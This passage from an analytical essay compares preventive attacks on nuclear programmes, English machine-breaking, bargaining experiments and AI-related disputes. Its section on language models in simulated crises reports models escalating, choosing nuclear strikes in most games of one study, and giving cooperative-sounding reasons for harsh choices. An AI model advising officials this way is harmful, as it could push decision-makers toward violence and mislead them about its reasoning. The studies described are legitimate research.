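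In April 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify an attack. China would have a few weapons, and the United States already had tens of thousands. He also doubted that the Americans could find every important site. They had misread the programme, expecting China to use plutonium when its first bomb used enriched uranium. In August the intelligence agencies thought a test before the end of the year unlikely. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

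### Which nuclear programmes get attacked

Fuhrmann finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies raided a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway to slow the German bomb project, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States hit Iraqi sites in the 1991 Gulf War. Before 2025, only two attacks came without warning outside a war or a standing confrontation over inspections, both by Israel. It destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007. The Osiraq raid killed 11 people, and neither raid led to a war.

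Fuhrmann also lists plans that governments took seriously and then dropped. Egypt planned to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. India and Pakistan each considered raiding the other in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a strike before calling it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant in the 1970s. The United States weighed an attack on North Korea in 1994.

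The table compares these cases with the states that have at least explored building a bomb. Scholars estimate that there are roughly 30 such states, depending on what counts as exploring.

| What other states did before the country had a bomb | Countries | Built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the programme | Germany, Iraq, Iran, Syria | 0 of 4 |
| Seriously considered an attack | China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa | 6 of 6 |
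| Neither | About 20, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France | 4 of about 20 |

About one programme in eight was attacked, and about one in three was either attacked or came close to it. The "neither" row includes the Soviet Union because its would-be attackers only discussed an attack. It also includes about 16 countries, such as Sweden and South Korea, that stopped before building a bomb, either by choice or under pressure from an ally.

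The four programmes failed for several reasons, so the last column alone does not show that attacks work. Germany was far from a bomb when it lost the war. The raid on Osiraq seems to have pushed Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The secret route was slower and more difficult, but a decade later Iraq was close to a bomb, and the effort ended only after defeat in 1991 and years of inspections. Attackers also choose programmes they think they can stop. Syria had one reactor to hit, whereas China had a network of plants that the Americans only partly understood.

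*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of when states attack each other's nuclear programmes. It compares every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, with the cases in which no state did. Attacks and plans to attack were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the country building the programme was highly autocratic, or when the two states' foreign policies were far apart. For example, Israel never bombed Algeria's reactors because the two countries had never fought a major war, even though Algeria may have wanted a weapon and did not recognise Israel.

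Other researchers later reran the analysis behind the 2010 journal version and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but the cases may still be coded incorrectly. Historians often learn of an abandoned plan only when a government opens its archives, so the list of near misses is probably too short for secretive states and for recent decades.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also report that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation does not deter attackers. Fuhrmann's own cases seem to contradict this, since Indian officials feared condemnation and the Americans held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. One possible reason is that much of the analysis counts serious plans the same as strikes, so a government that drops a plan because of the likely consequences looks the same as one that goes ahead. The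 consequences may strongly affect whether leaders order an attack even if they have little effect on whether leaders consider one.

The balance of power between the two states also affects the risk of conflict. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, studied states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons and found the risk highest when a dominant power faced a weak but rising state, as with the United States and Iraq or Israel and Syria. A dominant power can expect to win easily and has a lot to lose if the weaker state becomes able to hit back. Many scholars of war instead expect the most danger when a rising state is about to catch up with the leading one.

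Force against nuclear programmes has gone beyond bombing. Georgia Tech researchers found that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programmes, more than twice as many programmes as in the first row of the table. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* counts preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that they have become more common.

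### When a rival's programme is hidden

The power-shift condition assumes that everyone can see a state growing stronger, but nuclear programmes are usually secret. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) model how secrecy changes the argument. A state decides whether to start a weapons programme, and its rival, which sees that decision imperfectly, decides whether to attack.

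Suppose a rival's bomb would do a government 30 units of harm, and an attack that reliably prevents it would do the government 10 units of harm. If the government can see everything the rival does, it will attack as soon as the rival starts a bomb programme. The rival knows this and doesn't start, so peace holds even though the possible shift in power is large. But if the programme is hidden, the rival may hope to finish before anyone notices. The government then has to act on suspicion, and an attack is worthwhile whenever it thinks the chance of a programme is above one in three, because a third of 30 is 10.

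The more harm a bomb would do, the less certain the government must be to justify an attack. If the bomb would do 100 units of harm, a suspicion of one in ten is enough. If it would do only 8, the government will accept the bomb even when certain the rival is building one, as the Americans did with China. An attack that prevents only half of the harm requires twice the certainty, so in the original example the government would need to be at least two-thirds sure.

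In Debs and Monteiro's full model, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. The threat of attack deters most states from starting a nuclear programme, but the powerful state still attacks on ambiguous evidence because a war would harm it less than a nuclear-armed rival could. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

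Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add the passage of time. In their model, a hidden programme has an early stage, when it can't yet produce a bomb, and a late stage, when it may succeed at any moment. The rival receives occasional intelligence about its progress. While the programme seems to be in its early stage, the rival can wait. If it learns that the late stage has begun, it may attack at once, but if it learns too late, it has to accept a nuclear-armed opponent. A rival may therefore suspect a programme for years before suddenly going to war. Their earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), finds that a state that already has a new weapon is most likely to fight to keep it from others when the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and lasting.

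### Iran, 2025–2026

In little more than a decade, the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme has gone from negotiated limits to attack and war. In 2015 Iran accepted caps on enrichment and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, while Iran was still complying, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. It had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium before the strikes of June 2025. If enriched further, that would be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons effort until 2003.

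On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States later joined the campaign, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). President Trump said the nuclear sites had been obliterated.

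Iran refused to let inspectors back into the bombed sites or to explain what had happened to its stockpile of enriched uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that some of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that looked largely intact, and it believed most of the stockpile had survived, according to the Greek news site News.gr (2026).

On 26 February, American and Iranian negotiators met for the last time before the war. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, where some struck data centres, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

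American officials gave many reasons for the war with Iran. They wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, destroy its missiles and navy, end its support for allied militias, and bring down its government. Some said the attack pre-empted an imminent Iranian strike on American bases. President Trump said in April that he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was so deep underground, but the memorandum that the two governments signed on 17 June required Iran at least to dilute it (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026).

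The strikes of June 2025 were mainly about Iran's nuclear programme, but the war of 2026 was only partly about it. The United States and Iran were negotiating over enrichment when the war began, and without that dispute the United States would have had much less reason to join. But the attackers also killed Iran's head of state and called on his people to revolt, which went well beyond destroying enrichment plants. Iran also looked weak after recent mass protests. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct attacks in 2024, before anyone bombed an enrichment plant, so they might well have fought again without a nuclear dispute. Since the ceasefire broke down in July, the fighting has been largely over who controls the strait.

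Nobody outside Iran can say how much of the nuclear programme is left. Some months into the war, the IAEA told its members that it could not report the size, make-up or whereabouts of the enriched uranium, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. In November it still did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, Reuters reports. Israel believes Iran has stored some of the uranium, along with advanced centrifuges, under Pickaxe Mountain, according to Yeung's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* (2026). Earlier attacks had spared that site, and in July President Trump said the United States would hit it soon. He was still threatening to strike it in late November, although he said American officials had seen no real activity there, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

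This is close to what the hidden-programme models predict. Before June 2025 inspectors could at least weigh the uranium. The bombing removed much of Iran's capacity to enrich more, but it also ended the inspections other governments relied on to judge how close Iran was to a bomb. That made the next decision to attack or wait depend more on suspicion. An earlier Good Authority article, based on research into past attacks, warned that bombing was less likely to succeed in Iran than in Iraq or Syria because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites.

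The war was still going on in early December 2026. The American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, said the two campaigns would guarantee that Iran never has a nuclear weapon, and President Trump said he might order new strikes very soon, according to Republic World's *Iran Has Been Militarily Destroyed*. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had spent the previous week bombing missile sites along the strait, the Egyptian site El Balad (2026) reported. Iran had offered to stop fighting and reopen the strait within two days if the United States lifted the blockade. Its deputy foreign minister said on 6 December that Washington had not given a clear answer, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026). As far as outsiders know, Iran has not built a bomb.

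### Machine-breaking in England

The machine-breakers of industrialising England were fighting neighbours and employers who lived under the same government, and it took the owners' side.

The Luddites began smashing stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Knitters there had worked on frames for generations and objected mainly to employers who used them to make cheap, shoddy goods and paid low wages. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked shearing machines that threatened to abolish their trade. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Yorkshire Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, that April. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for his murder. Attacks resumed in 1816 and then faded, and the machines spread.

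The largest wave of machine-breaking came in the countryside. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk and husk, gave farm labourers up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered one the work of ten. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying these machines, and the "Captain Swing" riots, named after the signature on threatening letters, spread across 45 counties. There were more than 3,000 incidents by 1832, many of them arson. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

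Bad harvests, poverty and news of revolution in France also stirred up the labourers, so the machines might have been only a convenient target. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines themselves caused unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added machines recorded in agricultural surveys, and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one.

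That difference could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if some other local condition encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none of it, but the two groups had similar populations, spending on the poor and levels of unrest before 1830. If soil affected the riots only through the machines, the difference in riots between the two groups measures the machines' effect on rioting.

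By this method, each additional recorded machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots in a parish, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. Most machines never appeared in an advertisement, which would explain why the larger figure looks implausible next to the average of 0.3 riots per parish. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had a machine advertised. If coverage was about as poor elsewhere, each recorded machine stands for roughly nine real ones, and each real machine caused about 0.7 riots, still more than twice the parish average.

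Labourers seem to have rioted less where they could leave for other work. In the half of parishes nearest to one of 15 manufacturing centres, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze animals, leaving them with little to live on besides wages. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

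The army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. Judges commuted most of these, but 19 people were hanged and nearly 500 were transported to Australia. The rioters had killed nobody. Yet they may have got part of what they wanted. Caprettini and Voth (2017), an earlier version of the study, found that farmers in the areas that had rioted adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards, and that patenting there slowed too. The 2020 article leaves this finding out of its conclusions, so it is less secure than the main result. If it is right, the threat of more trouble made machines less attractive to farmers even though the government had suppressed the riots.

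### Counting the outcomes

The table counts these contests by outcome. It excludes attacks during wars already under way, and it counts Iran twice because the limits agreed in 2015 and the attack in 2025 were separate outcomes.

| Outcome | Number | Cases | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3 | Iraq 1981, Syria 2007, Iran 2025 | No war after the first two, a large war within a year of the third |
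| Acceptance | 6 | Soviet Union, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa | No rival went to war to take the bomb away |
| Negotiated limits | 2 | North Korea 1994, Iran 2015 | Both agreements broke down within ten years |
| Repression | 2 | Luddites, Swing rioters | Machine-breaking stopped, and the machines stayed legal |

These 13 outcomes are not a random sample, because the nuclear cases come from a list of programmes that somebody attacked or considered attacking. The list excludes the many programmes that nobody considered attacking. Even in this group, acceptance was twice as common as attack. Acceptance has been peaceful so far in that no state has fought to disarm a nuclear power, but India and Pakistan have fought each other since both had the bomb.

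No case ended in the full shared control that Baruch proposed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came closest. It let five states keep their bombs while most others promised never to build any, in return for help with nuclear power and a vague commitment to disarmament. The treaty combines shared rules with uncontested dominance, and it has probably prevented more nuclear programmes than bombing has.

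### How AI differs

An enrichment plant has an obvious purpose, and instruments around the world can detect a nuclear test. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing, and no comparable event shows that an AI system has become good enough to shift the balance of power. In the models of Debs and Monteiro and of Bas and Coe, this kind of uncertainty makes a government more likely to attack a rival that was far from a breakthrough, or to wait until the breakthrough has already happened.

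Nuclear weapons spread slowly because each new country has to produce its own fissile material, which takes years and large plants. Knowledge was never the main obstacle. Knowledge and software make up much more of what AI requires, and both are easy to copy. Bombing Osiraq destroyed Iraq's only reactor of its kind, whereas the software in a bombed data centre may also be stored elsewhere. Faster spread also shortens a lead, and Bas and Coe found that a shift in power is less likely to cause war if it won't last.

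Governments owned the early bomb programmes. In the United States, a 1946 law put fissile material and the plants that made it under federal ownership. By contrast, private companies build the leading AI systems and sell them to customers in many countries, perhaps including the country that feels threatened. If that country attacked, it could therefore harm its own businesses that use these systems.

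Advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways, but it is privately owned, as threshing machines were. People who want to stop it are therefore likely to face a state that protects the owners' property, as the Luddites did. They may also have fewer other jobs to turn to. The threshing machine replaced one job in one season, so labourers near Manchester could leave farm work for the mills. AI that matched experts at most kinds of mental work could also replace workers in the offices and factories where displaced people would otherwise look for jobs.

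## Experiments and simulated crises

In a laboratory, researchers can repeat the same dispute many times and change one feature of it. They can't do this with history, for example by rerunning the July crisis of 1914 with slower armies or the Chinese bomb programme with a less secretive China. However, the players in an experiment risk a few dollars instead of their lives.

### Fighting over money

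In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), the political scientist Kai Quek tested bargaining theory's two main explanations for war, hidden information and unenforceable promises. Players bargained over money and could fight instead of agreeing. Fighting became much more common when one side was about to grow stronger and could not bind itself to keep a deal. When power was due to shift, hiding information did not significantly change how often players fought. This supports Powell's view that theorists had relied too heavily on hidden information to explain war, but only for disputes where the balance of power is changing. Hidden information could still matter a great deal between rivals whose strength is stable.

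Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) varied how likely players were to meet again. People usually cooperate more when they expect another meeting, because each can punish the other's bad behaviour later. But Tingley's players also faced changes in bargaining strength, and a higher chance of meeting again led to more wasteful outcomes. Powell's model predicts this when one side is losing strength.

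Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas studied a related reason to fight in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014). Rivals who settle have to contest the prize again later, but a victory can spare the winner those contests. Participants in their experiment chose conflict more often as the future became more important. Governments would have the same incentive if they expected control of advanced AI to determine the balance of power for generations and believed that a victory would last.

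A rising side can reduce the danger of preventive war by compensating its rival before the balance of power shifts. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had players bargain in two stages, with one of them gaining strength in between. Preventive wars almost disappeared when fighting was expensive and the rising side made a large enough offer in the first stage. This result is consistent with the theory.

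Fear can also cause attacks when players have no dispute over how to divide money. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi gave players a button that cost the user a little money, cost the other player much more, and stopped the other player from striking back. If nobody pressed it, both kept all their money. Players attacked far more often when both had a button than when only one did. A player whose opponent has no button has nothing to fear, so the difference in attack rates measures the effect of fear. The few attacks by players who were safe look like spite or curiosity.

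These experiments show that the mechanisms can operate in real people. Small stakes are less of a problem for this purpose than they seem, because the theory depends on the relative size of the payoffs. But the rate of fighting in a laboratory is weak evidence of the rate among governments, because a player may lose only ten dollars and never has to explain a war to soldiers' families.

### Leaving the contest

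Few experiments let a player leave a fight, and those that do have mixed results. The closest example is *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), by Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta. Two players could each spend money to win a prize, but first one of them could offer to pay the other to give it up. In one version, a player who accepted the payment had to leave, while in the other, that player could take the money and fight anyway.

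Binding payments reduced conflict, as the theory predicts. But recipients rejected about 30 per cent of the binding offers, which in theory they should have accepted. The experimenters had removed both hidden information and broken promises, so neither explains these refusals, and a good deal of fighting remained. Unenforceable payments also helped, though less. Players who exchanged them often spent less on the fight that followed, although in theory such payments should be useless.

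In *When Parity Promotes Peace* (2014), the two researchers and Timothy Shields then let players use a coin toss to decide who got a prize they could not divide, though either side could insist on fighting for it. The option of a coin toss reduced conflict between evenly matched players. It also did so between very unequal ones, although the stronger player would have done better on average by fighting. This is some evidence for Powell's argument about lotteries, but players in the laboratory had to accept the result of the toss.

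Exit can also change who takes part. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes (1993) used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. When people could decline to play, players earned more in total. People who intended to cooperate tended to expect others to cooperate and were more willing to play, while many who intended to betray expected betrayal and stayed out.

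But people are less willing to leave when the prize is large. In *Endogenous Entry in Contests* (2012), John Morgan, Henrik Orzen and Martin Sefton let players choose between a contest and a safe payment. A larger prize led more players to enter and to spend more. With a small prize, those who entered earned less than they would have by staying out, so too few players took the safe payment. A company or government offered a comfortable second place in AI might likewise keep competing if it thought first place was worth vastly more.

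In all these games, people who leave can no longer harm those who stay, so the experiments provide little evidence about rivals who would remain dangerous after leaving, as the Terrans believe the Cosmists would.

### Fairness and overconfidence

The 30 per cent of players who turned down a binding payment probably did so partly because it was small. Economists have studied this reaction for decades with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People refuse offers below a fifth of the total about half the time, although a player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

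This makes the bargaining range narrower than the theory suggests. In the earlier example, B could expect 0.3 of the prize from a war, so it should accept 0.35. But a B who thinks half is fair may reject 0.35 and fight, even though it expects to end up with less. Fairness can also make peace more likely. Kimbrough and Sheremeta's players made more equal offers than the theory predicts, perhaps because they disliked taking nearly everything or expected a very unequal offer to be refused. Rivals would also fear a rising power less if they trusted it to be fair later.

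It is harder to see any benefit in overconfidence. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues (2006) had people play leaders in a simulated dispute over newly discovered diamonds, and first asked them how well they expected to do. On average the players expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Fearon assumes that rational leaders with the same information will agree about the odds, but many of these players were too optimistic even though they had no secret intelligence about one another.

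### People in simulated AI crises

Crisis exercises are much less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their choices are more realistic and their players more experienced. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or security research for *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Working in 48 teams, they advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. American warships faced a swarm of small Chinese militia boats, and the teams had to decide how far to rely on a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second part of the game, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. The researchers then told some teams that China was trying to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo.

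The teams' choices depended on how China reacted. Information about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no significant difference. As a bargaining theorist would expect, the teams responded mainly to their rival's apparent intentions and much less to the technology that had caused the accident.

That exercise was about an AI weapon. RAND, an American research institute, runs a series of exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches people across most mental work. Participants play the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to a sudden advance. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which participants who believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have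 to bypass its normal procedures. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was.

All participants received the same scenario, so their disagreement came from their beliefs about the technology. This resembles the preventive motive in the bargaining models. The exercise can't show whether AGI would give its first builder such an advantage, and a more aggressive recommendation isn't necessarily a call for war.

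In another game, *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies over several simulated years of AI development. Drawing on the experience of people who had run 43 sessions over four years, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) report that races between players tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a whole game. These are the organisers' impressions rather than counts of outcomes. The organisers also wrote the rules, which affect how easily a game can end in shared control.

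### Language models as players

Researchers have also had language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the leaders. These simulations are inexpensive, and researchers can repeat them hundreds of times. The results show how a particular model behaves in a particular set-up, which matters if officials ask models for advice. They are weaker evidence about human leaders, because a model has no country or family to lose.

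In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and they kept building up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5, in games that began peacefully, 0.21 per cent of actions were nuclear. The eight nations took nearly 600 actions in a game, so this is about one nuclear action per game. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025.

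Small changes to the set-up can greatly alter these rates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a simplified version of the same game with one small model. Making the model's answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about how to reduce tension cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. But a user who wanted aggressive advice could presumably get it just as easily.

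Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison with experts, giving their Taiwan crisis to three models as well as to the 48 human teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate by itself, so the closer overall match does not make it the best substitute for a person. It fired more often when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. The personalities the models were asked to play had little effect, and a team of pacifists made much the same decisions as a team of "aggressive sociopaths".

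*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what random choice would produce, since each decision offered three to six options. Both students and models chose harsher actions in the second round, but the models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. Their stated reasons were therefore a poor guide to how forceful their choices were.

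### Talking, deadlines and a third player

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game to change one condition at a time. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends when anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking a peaceful opponent, second best when both stay peaceful, third best when both attack, and worst when attacked while doing nothing. Four models played 80 games under each set of conditions.

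| Conditions | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

The pattern fits the theory. When both sides know which round is last, each has a reason to attack in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But the models went 1.7 rounds on average before one attacked, which is longer than this reasoning predicts.

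Players could read each other's messages only from the second round, yet nearly all the wars began in the first, so the fall from 65 to 42.5 per cent when messages were allowed can't be due to anything the models said to each other. They may have been more patient because they expected to talk, or they may have reacted to the wording of the instructions. Chupilkin warns against applying the rates to real states. The game also has no way to divide a prize, buy off a rival or leave, so war and inaction are the only possible results.

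### Why the nuclear results disagree

Two studies seem to give opposite answers about whether recent models would use nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 crises between invented nuclear powers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to standalone multiple-choice questions about nuclear choices facing real countries, such as how far to escalate a crisis or whether to build a bomb.

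The figures below are for nuclear use itself, leaving out threats.

| Study | What the models did | What the rate counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Ran eight nations for 14 days | Share of all actions | 0 to 0.21%, or about 7% without safety training |
| Payne | Played out a crisis against another model | Share of games | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answered separate questions | Share of answers about escalation | Under 2% |

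The three rates measure different things. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, so a typical game had about 31 chances for someone to use a nuclear weapon. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent risk, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the risk would have to be about 9 per cent per choice.

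The rest of the difference probably comes mostly from the set-up, because similar models took part in both studies. GPT-5.2, which was in both, used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, but in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation in the study by Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games, an opponent responded to each move and losses accumulated. Payne also included random accidents that made a chosen action more violent, and at least one occurred in 86 per cent of games.

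Most of the nuclear use in these games was tactical, meaning limited strikes short of all-out nuclear war. A model reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident escalated a lesser nuclear option chosen by GPT-5.2. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines seem to have greatly increased escalation. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's highest move in a game was typically 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the increase. Payne also found that every game between a rising and a declining power included reasoning about acting before the balance of power shifted. This is weak evidence that models arrive at preventive war on their own, because the instructions told at least some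 of them that the opportunity might not come again.

Over more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight available moves for giving ground, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. Human governments do give way, as France did at Fashoda. Simulations with these models would therefore miss most cases of uncontested dominance and could make violence look more common than it is.

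Neither study had human players for comparison. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined records of American wargames from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and officers who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's 95 per cent looks high by that standard, although the games differed in many ways. On acquiring nuclear weapons, models may be more restrained than governments. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should seek them, every model answered no at least 99 per cent of the time. About ten of the roughly 30 governments that explored building a bomb built one.

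The models chose to threaten more often than to strike, and chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers about escalation. When a model was asked the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

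A fixed list of answers can also hide a willingness to compromise. In the arms control questions, models had to either cooperate or refuse, and two of them refused about 70 per cent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

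## Contests over AI from 2021 to 2026

Wargame players know that nobody will really lose a company or a war. In the real contests over AI so far, people have lost jobs, lawsuits and elections, and a few have turned to violence. It matters who was on each side because most of the parties lived under a government that could enforce a contract or make an arrest.

### Founders who fell out

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela and several senior colleagues left too, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. They had lost confidence in how OpenAI's leaders would handle a technology they expected to become very powerful. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

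Anthropic's split from OpenAI was close to the best case in bargaining theory, in which each side leaves with a full version of what they were contesting. Anthropic's founders took their knowledge with them, and OpenAI kept its models, most of its staff and its partnership with Microsoft. Anthropic had to raise money for computers, but investors were willing to provide it.

The next dispute ended without a separation. OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman. The board also asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with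 Anthropic, which would have undone the separation of 2021, but he declined. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

OpenAI's directors controlled the company but could not make its employees stay. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission. A board that believes this can make a strong threat, because it has little to lose. But if OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which already had rights to much of the technology, and the board would have had no say over that work. The employees' ability to leave decided the contest. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

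Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI is older. He, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. When they discussed adding a company to raise money in 2017, Musk asked for a majority of the shares and initial control, which he said would soon shrink. Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, replied by email that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want that, but the way he negotiated made them doubt it. They faced a commitment problem, because even if Musk was sincere, they had no reliable way to hold him to his word once the company had built something worth controlling. Musk left the board in 2018, launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024.

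Musk accused them of enriching themselves at the expense of a charity. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and the reversal of a 2025 restructuring that had made OpenAI's commercial arm a public benefit corporation. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, and Musk said he would appeal.

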